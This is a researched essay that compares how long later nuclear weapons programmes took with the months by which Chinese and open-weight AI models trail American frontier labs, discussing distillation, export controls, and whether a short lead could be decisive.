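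The failures are better evidence than the longer build times that something had changed. If a project's starting date had no bearing on its success, the chance that the ten successes would include all seven of the earliest projects would be less than 1 percent.

An average of successful projects also leaves out the states that had the most trouble, such as Libya, which spent 33 years on its project without getting a bomb. Of all the projects, including those that failed, six of the seven early ones had produced a bomb within ten years, compared with only one of the ten later ones, South Africa's. The total years spent on all projects, divided by the number of successes, come to 7.6 for the early projects and 53 for the later ones. The second figure doesn't predict how long a new project would take, because some governments stopped for reasons that had little to do with how the work was going.

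Hymans calls his data "hardly unimpeachable". He took most of it from a list by two other political scientists, then added Yugoslavia and Syria and removed Argentina, which he believes never had a bomb project. He reports that other lists show the same trend.

### One centrifuge in several countries

Several later projects received foreign gas centrifuge technology for enriching uranium. Comparing what they did with it gives some idea of how much the help mattered.

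The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges during the war but gave up on them because they were too unreliable. Gernot Zippe, the Austrian prisoner who ran the centrifuge experiments in the Soviet Union, helped to solve that problem. According to Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp in Physics Today (2008), American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe after the Soviets released him in the summer of 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. This led to new centrifuges in the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The three European countries set up a joint company, Urenco.

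The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes American officials' warnings, more than fifty years earlier, that a determined country could build a centrifuge plant in secret. The American government classified the technology, but the most important leak happened in Europe. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India exploded its first device in 1974. He copied centrifuge designs, took them to Pakistan, and used them and his contacts in Europe to build the plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to other countries.

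Pakistan may also have had help from China. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave it bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the project, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. His judgement depends on when Pakistan finished. Hymans puts its first operational weapon in about 1990, eight years after the reported gift. If Pakistan was ready by the mid-1980s, the Chinese uranium could have saved it some years of waiting for its own. Pakistan did not test a weapon until May 1998, about two weeks after India tested again.

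Iraq started in 1982 and spent roughly a billion dollars, but it produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. In the summer of 1987 it also began a secret centrifuge programme, which struggled until several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco machine. Iraq tested the machine just before the Gulf War of January 1991. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb within months from uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for reactors. That attempt made almost no progress, and the war and the inspections that followed ended the project.

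Libya began its project in 1970. It became one of Khan's main customers, buying blueprints for a bomb and the equipment for an entire centrifuge plant. Hymans writes that the project still made almost no progress. Muammar Gaddafi gave it up in 2003, and the inspectors who came to collect the equipment found much of it in the original packing crates. Dennis points out that Gaddafi had also bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use.

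North Korea started in about 1980 and made plutonium for its first bomb. It shut down its plutonium plants in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and they stayed shut for about eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to enriching uranium. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, North Korea denied this, but it reopened the plants, expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It first tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea had also been in contact with Khan, and in 2010 it showed American visitors a centrifuge plant. But it had already tested twice by then, so centrifuges probably did not affect the date of its first bomb.

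South Africa was much faster than the other later projects. By Hymans's dates, it decided to build a bomb in 1974 and had one in 1979. The United States had supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but South African engineers developed their own enrichment method, which the government announced in 1970. Much of the slowest work was therefore under way before the project officially began, as it had been in France. The government later dismantled its six weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

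Pakistan succeeded and Libya failed with similar centrifuge designs. Pakistan also had Khan, who had worked at Urenco and knew its suppliers. Iraq, too, had engineers who knew the machines, and it took about three and a half years from starting its centrifuge programme to testing a machine. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987, and the earliest tests with uranium that it has admitted to took place in 1999. The comparison is rough, because Iran was at war until 1988 and may not have been in a hurry, and testing a single machine is much easier than building a plant. But it suggests that experienced people helped more than drawings, as they had when Nikolaus Riehl made uranium metal for Stalin.

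### Iran since 2002

Iran's centrifuge programme became public in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment in November 2003 while it negotiated with European governments, and resumed it in January 2006. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped working on the weapon itself in 2003. If that is right, Iran has spent much of the time since then close to a bomb without trying to finish one, and the long duration listed for it in Hymans's table is a poorer measure of its engineers' ability.

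In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept stricter inspections. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States then bombed the three main ones. Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" them, while a preliminary American intelligence report suggested that they had set the programme back by months, according to Michigan Public (2025). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed that report as low-confidence. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the damage severe but told a Swiss newspaper that Iran still had the technical knowledge and could rebuild its centrifuges, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

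The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the enrichment site at Natanz was damaged further. Grossi doubted that bombing could end the programme, and predicted in Fox News' *Strikes may set Iran back, likely won't end nuclear program* that the uranium and the capacity to enrich it would remain.

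Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. That could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since the attacks. Grossi, the UN nuclear chief, thinks much of it is probably still at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief*. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the war began before inspectors could visit. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

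Hymans warned in 2013 that bombing could speed up an Iranian bomb. He suspected Iran's best scientists had been reluctant to give the ayatollahs a weapon, and thought an attack would rally them behind the project. By late 2026 Iranian politics had moved in that direction. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (The Insider, 2026). The foreign ministry admitted there was a debate but said nobody had decided to leave (Profile, 2026).

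There was no public sign that the technical work had sped up. Grossi said in October that he had seen no indication of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). This is weak evidence, because a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide and inspectors had mostly been denied access. If Iran built a bomb now, it would have taken about 41 years from Hymans's starting date, and the mean for the later successful projects would rise to 23 years.

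### Whether leaders got in their experts' way

Hymans rejects several simple explanations for the slowdown. Lack of money doesn't explain it, because the states that succeeded were poorer on average at the start than those that failed. Lack of experience doesn't either, since most of the later states had run a research reactor for years, while the Americans, Soviets and British started with none. The choice of bomb material also doesn't explain it, because enriching uranium has not been consistently slower than making plutonium.

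Hymans thinks the main cause was bad management. He argues that a project runs well when its scientists and engineers have enough resources, control their own work and care about the result, usually out of national pride. Using terms from the sociologist Max Weber, he calls a state "legal-rational" if its institutions keep politicians out of technical decisions and "neopatrimonial" if a strongman can interfere in anything. Neopatrimonial leaders who badly want a bomb tend to interfere more, reward flatterers and demoralise the people they depend on. Most of the later projects were in such states. Hymans treats China as an exception because Nie Rongzhen protected its experts from Mao.

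In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann objects that the theory fits the fastest projects badly. The United States had the fastest project, but it scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Stalin's Soviet Union, which had the second-fastest, was neopatrimonial. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses leaders' determination too quickly. The Americans were fighting a world war, while Brazil needed a bomb less as its security improved.

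Hymans replies that he compares only states that had committed to building a bomb. He grants that their commitment still varied, but argues that an eager leader could hurt a project as well as help it. He also says that institutions lie on a spectrum and don't determine the outcome, which makes his theory more plausible but harder to test. He admits that the index is crude, and in his case studies he relies instead on his own reading of each country's history. A historian who knows how a project ended may too easily see good or bad management in it.

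Hymans's main example of interference is Iraq, but another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they made little progress. Their leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was himself authoritarian. He kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on one technique when a proven alternative was available. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over only in 1987. The centrifuge programme began that year and progressed fairly quickly under him, though the German engineers deserve much of the credit. Kampani places more blame than Hymans does on Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled people. He also asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

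Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues nearly the opposite in *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya. She argues that leaders supervised too little because both states were too weak to plan their projects or check on them. Iraq's slow years before 1987 fit her account better than Hymans's, and so does Libya, which barely had an organisation to interfere with. Weak organisations therefore seem to be a large part of the explanation, but there is less evidence that interference weakened them. Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite bad government.

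### Obstruction, from export controls to bombing

Foreign governments also tried to stop the later projects. The countries that first followed the United States had faced little more than American secrecy and an attempt to buy up uranium ore. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and after India's test of 1974 the main suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed to tighten their export rules.

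Hymans gives the treaty little credit for the slowdown because, by general agreement, its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not discover the scale of Iraq's project until after the 1991 war. The International Atomic Energy Agency offered stricter inspection rules in 1997, and 127 countries now apply them, but most of the later projects had started long before. Lisa Langdon Koch argues, by contrast, that export controls delayed projects even when they could not stop them, because governments had to find other suppliers or change their plans.

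Koch's argument is plausible because weak rules can slow a project simply by making it hide. Khan offered Iraq centrifuge designs, and Iraq refused because it feared a trap. Secrecy also keeps a project away from outside experts who might notice its mistakes. Kampani observes that political leaders can't judge technical work, and that secrecy makes it harder for them to tell good scientists from bad ones. In an extreme case that did not involve a bomb, Ronald Richter, a physicist who had never published a peer-reviewed paper, convinced Argentina's president, Juan Perón, that he had achieved controlled fusion on an island in the Andes.

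Bombing has had mixed results. Israel destroyed a half-built Iraqi reactor in 1981. Hymans argues that the reactor was no real threat and that the attack prompted Iraq's secret bomb project. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor site in Syria in 2007, and no later Syrian project has come to light. The effects of sabotage are harder to assess. Dennis mentions the Stuxnet computer worm, which targeted Iran's enrichment plant, and Hymans cites a report that many Iranian students switched to nuclear subjects after a young engineer in the programme was killed.

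Of the seven countries whose projects produced no bomb, only Libya and Yugoslavia clearly lacked the ability to finish. South Korea gave up mainly because the United States, which protected it, objected. Defeat in war stopped Iraq, which might have failed even with more time. Syria's project ended when it lost its reactor, Brazil lost interest, and Iran may have chosen to stop short of a bomb. The high failure rate after 1970 therefore probably exaggerates how hard the bomb had become to build, because it also reflects outside pressure and changes of mind.

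### When foreign help made a difference

Political scientists also disagree about how much foreign help speeds up a bomb project. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that states that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to get the bomb. Fuhrmann makes a similar argument about civil nuclear aid, especially for states under threat. Hymans thinks foreign help greatly benefits well-run projects but does far less for badly run ones and can even set them back. He cites the statistical tests in Alexander Montgomery's chapter *Stop Helping Me* as evidence for his view over Fuhrmann's.

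Hymans's best example of foreign help that harmed a bomb project is Yugoslavia. From the early 1950s, many young Yugoslav scientists and engineers trained in leading Western laboratories. When President Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, many of the people he needed, including several founders of the nuclear programme, had left for better careers abroad. Fuhrmann struggles to think of another project where this happened. He believes Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would have done better with more trained people. Hymans replies that he never claimed aid always does harm.

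The individual cases fit Hymans's weaker claim quite well. Soviet aid saved China years because China had engineers who could finish the plants, while Libya got almost nothing from a more complete set of equipment. Statistical comparisons also understate the value of aid, because states often seek help when they can't do the work themselves and would have been slow anyway. Libya, for example, might have spent 33 years without a bomb whatever Khan had sold it.

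### Easier technology and less capable builders

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp examined about twenty national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Fourteen countries got centrifuges with very few people and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Bomb projects began to fail in those same decades.

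These findings conflict less than they seem to. Building a centrifuge is only the first step in building an enrichment plant, and Iran took 19 years to go from its first blueprints to its first complete set of linked centrifuges, in 2006. Kemp and Hymans also agree that a state must know how to run a research programme, and Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that did not.

Later projects also took longer or failed because different states attempted them. Before 1970, capable industrial states such as Britain and France built bombs. Afterwards, most states with comparable industry and institutions didn't try, so the later projects were mainly in countries that would have found any large technical project difficult. At least twenty countries have built or acquired centrifuges, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), and most of them never built a bomb. Italy and Sweden,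 for example, developed the technology themselves but didn't go on to build a weapon. Kemp suggests that such countries were satisfied with having the option, or valued their ties with the United States more than a weapon.

Two veterans of the American nuclear programme, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, claimed in 2009 that any well-industrialised country could build a bomb in less than three years. Hymans treats the slow projects after 1970 as evidence against such claims. But Pakistan, Libya and North Korea were not well industrialised, and South Korea, which was industrialising fast, stopped under American pressure. South Africa came closest to the kind of country Reed and Stillman meant, and it took five years with its enrichment method already worked out.

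## How far AI followers trail the leaders, and how they catch up

Other states built their first bomb four to sixty-one years after the United States, while AI developers usually catch up with the leaders within a year. The leaders are American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They make frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability, and mostly let customers use them only through their own services. The best-known followers are Chinese, and many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

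### The measured lags

The lag is the time between the release of a leader's model and the release of a follower's model that performs about as well. The research institute Epoch AI measures performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses benchmarks from five fields.

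| Estimate by | Followers and skill | Period or model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, general | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese, general | Since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open-weight, hacking | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Open-weight, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
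| CAISI | Chinese, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |

The estimates differ partly because "about as well" can mean several things, and the same test results support any lag from four to seven months depending on the meaning. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no model had been significantly better. It resampled the test results to allow for chance, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open-weight model has to have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate Epoch reports for the best score since September 2024, 14 points a year.

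New models also come out only every few weeks or months, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag depends on whether the follower is compared with the next model above or below it. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. That score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind GPT-5 and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

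Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. These percentages are a poor measure of the lag in time. Kimi K2.6 scored only 5 percent below OpenAI's best model of the same month, although it was five to eight months behind.

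Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, led to similar claims. A Bloomberg Businessweek article, which appeared in Spanish in El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), said it had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The magazine had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. Because nearly every model can do this task, it is a good test of price but doesn't show which model is ahead. On much harder hacking tasks, a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

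Later estimates cluster around six or seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind in hacking. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave a lag of six and a half months for Chinese models in general. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. The best Chinese model then scored 47 on another index, compared with 65 for the best American one, but a recent change to the index's tests had slightly lowered Chinese scores. It is too early to tell whether the lag is growing.

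### What the measurements leave out

Developers can train a model towards well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It finds that public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four months would then be nearer eight. Private benchmarks may overstate the lag somewhat, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may not work as well as the original.

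All these estimates also count from the leader's release date, not from when it had the model working. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 newsletter article, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. That figure is the writer's own guess, but release dates probably do understate the lead.

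The lag also shows how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The followers may need more or less time than that to reach today's best models. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched an OpenAI model released only 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Fable 5 was well ahead of both. AISI likewise warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months can't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking skill that two American models made in April 2026.

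### DeepSeek and OpenAI's o1

A fast follower is a developer that matches a leader's capability soon afterwards, with some help from what the leader revealed. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming.

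OpenAI announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. It also published charts showing that the model improved with more training and with more time to think. But it did not explain the method in detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors learned that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but had to find out the rest themselves.

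DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that this was four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, whereas open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Four months may slightly understate the lag, because OpenAI released the full o1, which was better than the preview, in December 2024. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored almost exactly the same as the full o1 on Epoch's index, which would make the lag just over five months.

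DeepSeek was quick partly because it already had most of what it needed. In early 2024 it had published its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a program scores them, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the model learns to write more like them. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate what score to expect, but GRPO does not. DeepSeek had also invented MLA, a way of compressing what a model stores about the text so far, so that long answers take less memory.

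DeepSeek also started from a strong general model, V3, which it released in December 2024 and had probably been preparing before o1-preview appeared. Epoch estimates that V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ including V3. So over four-fifths of R1's computing went into a model that DeepSeek would have built anyway, and only the reasoning stage had to wait for OpenAI's example.

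Epoch speculates that o1 took ten times as many operations to train as R1. The difference is large, but smaller than newspapers made it seem when they reported that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million. That sum covered the final training of V3, but not the earlier research and experiments.

Whether DeepSeek also trained on the output of OpenAI's models is disputed. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and their results suggest DeepSeek used text from OpenAI's models and later from Google's. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), treats this evidence cautiously, partly because he has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have trained on data from DeepSeek's. Either way, DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI didn't show it.

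Several other companies had reasoning models within months. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If this hearsay is true, a well-equipped laboratory needed little more than the knowledge that reasoning models worked.

### Published work

Researchers can sometimes reproduce a result from a rough description. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Ho writes that a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. The team's system scored 80 percent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and may have used about half as much computing.

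Publication can narrow the gap only so much, because the leaders also read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models. Ho adds that a follower who learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything they needed.

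Followers can save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, leading companies pay a premium for new training data and for the simulated tasks that models practise on. Sellers often offer the same material to others months later at a much lower price. This practice is legal and gets little attention, and nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves followers.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how a developer chooses questions to suit the skills it wants, sends them to a strong model, and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about developers who do it with a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

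The technique works. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. On a difficult mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the largest of these Qwen models scored 72.6 percent. The smallest scored only 28.9 percent, so a model can be too small to learn much of what its teacher can do.

Information about how much Chinese developers have distilled from American models comes mainly from the American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the three companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for about 13 million exchanges, mostly on programming. OpenAI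 and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

Anthropic's later accusations involved larger numbers. In June it told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and accused Xiaomi of collecting its customers' programming sessions with Claude.

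These remain allegations. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its own records, so the totals are probably about right. Outsiders would find it harder to check who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it urges the government, in an essay on AI competition with China, to restrict both distillation and chip exports. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The denials and the accusations could both be true, because a developer could have used Claude's answers heavily and still owe most of its progress to something else.

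SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on material from the public internet. Anthropic had also agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026).

Estimates of how much time distillation saves are rough. Ho guesses that it lets a developer reach similar general ability with several times less computing. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, whose work ChinaTalk summarises, starts from the leading American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power over the Chinese ones. It calculates that this alone should put the American companies 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

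The two estimates agree quite well. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, and saving six and a half months corresponds to using a quarter of the computing power. But both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and Qwen, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The Institute's figure also fits a lead of about six and a half months. If the American lead is nine months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate when unreleased models are counted, distillation and all other forms of catching up have together closed only about four months of the 13-month gap.

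Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that people overrate distillation. He accepts that answers from a frontier model give a follower a very good start in training a reasoning model, but doubts that cutting off access would slow the Chinese developers much. Ho argues that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, so a follower must also build the systems for that.

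American companies are making distillation harder, which provides a rough test of these views. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are obtaining 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Neither company's figures are independent, and resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Programming ability is also hard to protect, because customers have to see the code a model writes, and a follower can check whether that code works and train on it. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably in 2027.

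### Theft, hiring and original research

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working on ventures in China. Nobody has shown that the files helped a Chinese developer catch up, and they did not include the weights of a frontier model. Stolen weights would be far more useful, because the thief could run the model straight away. ChinaTalk lists theft of weights among the ways China could benefit from American work but gives no proven example.

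Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. China has probably lost more than it has gained from such moves so far. Ho reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for Chinese prices. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers got their first degree in China and that a growing share stay to work there. China's AI developers may therefore depend less on people returning from abroad than its bomb project did.

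GRPO and MLA show that Chinese researchers can do original work, and a shortage of computing power gives them a strong reason to look for efficient methods. Ho doubts that they find such methods faster than the leaders. Testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and companies with plenty of it introduced most of the important ones, including reasoning models. Original research still matters to a follower, because it takes skilled people to recognise which published ideas are worth copying and to make them work.

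### Money and chips

Chinese developers have much less money than the American leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Ho. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give away many of their best models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The Chinese state could make up some of the difference, and Ho sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that it wants to.

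Chinese developers can't freely buy the most advanced AI chips, because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Developers have got around the rules by smuggling chips and renting computing power in other Asian countries. The American government tightened the rules on renting in the autumn of 2026. Zhipu then delayed its next models because it could not get enough advanced chips, according to a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware cites. Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, had suggested earlier that year that the gap with the United States might be widening.

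DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The switch may be slow, since DeepSeek has to rewrite software made for Nvidia's American chips, and Ho expects Chinese chip production to remain a problem for two or three years. In the longer run, the restrictions could make China less dependent on American suppliers by giving Huawei customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

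The measured lags do not clearly show that the restrictions have worked. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, and the lag in 2026 was close to that average. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up or taken the lead. Epoch's measurements of the Chinese lag begin after the first restrictions, so we can't test that claim by comparing them with an earlier period. Even without controls, Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips than American companies because they had less money.

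The restrictions probably do slow the followers, because a model's quality depends heavily on computing power and developers have gone to great trouble to get around the restrictions. Nobody knows how many months they add. That may remain true even if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, because the American government tightened the rental rules at about the same time as American companies strengthened their defences against distillation.

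## Whether the nuclear record predicts the length of an AI lead

Chinese AI developers trail the American leaders by about seven months, whereas no country built a nuclear bomb within four years of the United States. Some writers on AI have still used the nuclear record to judge how long an AI lead could last, and others have used it to judge whether even a short lead would let its holder dominate everyone else.

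### What writers have taken from the bomb

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a guide to the book for a reading group on the forum LessWrong, reports that he found the leading projects in past technology races were ahead by a few months to a few years. Bostrom thought a lead of that length might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly.

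*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes similar claims by people who don't use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes of a decisive economic advantage. Anyone who expects that much from a lead has good reason to want AI companies to guard their secrets better, since a lead in methods gives little advantage if a rival can steal them.

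Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) write in *A Cold War Model for AI* that the American nuclear monopoly lasted "only four years before Soviet scientists achieved parity", and they expect that an attempt to monopolise AI would also give way to mutual deterrence. But after its first test, the Soviet Union was still far from parity with the United States, which had about 170 bombs.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks this began a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, though he calls the analogy imperfect. He also reports Anthropic's estimate that others, including foreign developers, would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. His comparison is therefore more about how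 a rival might feel during the lead than about how long the lead lasts.

Commenters on KatjaGrace's guide disagree about whether the four-year monopoly could have been decisive. JoshuaFox suggests that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and ended up dominating the world. Lumifer replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and thinks an attack would have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

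The American military's 1949 assessment was closer to Lumifer's view. But the small stockpile is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States kept it small partly by choice. A government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have kept building bombs and bombers at wartime speed. The United States gained little from its lead, but it had not prepared to use that lead and misjudged how long it would last, so the record doesn't settle what a more ruthless government could have done.

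An AI developer might be able to use a short lead sooner than a nuclear state could. Every additional bomb needed more fissile material, so a usable arsenal took years to build, but once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

Being first may also matter much less than all these writers assume. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and which every developed country now has. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that the race for the bomb mattered during the Second World War, but is less sure that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. Using the bomb as a guide to AI partly assumes that AI will be more like a weapon than like electricity.

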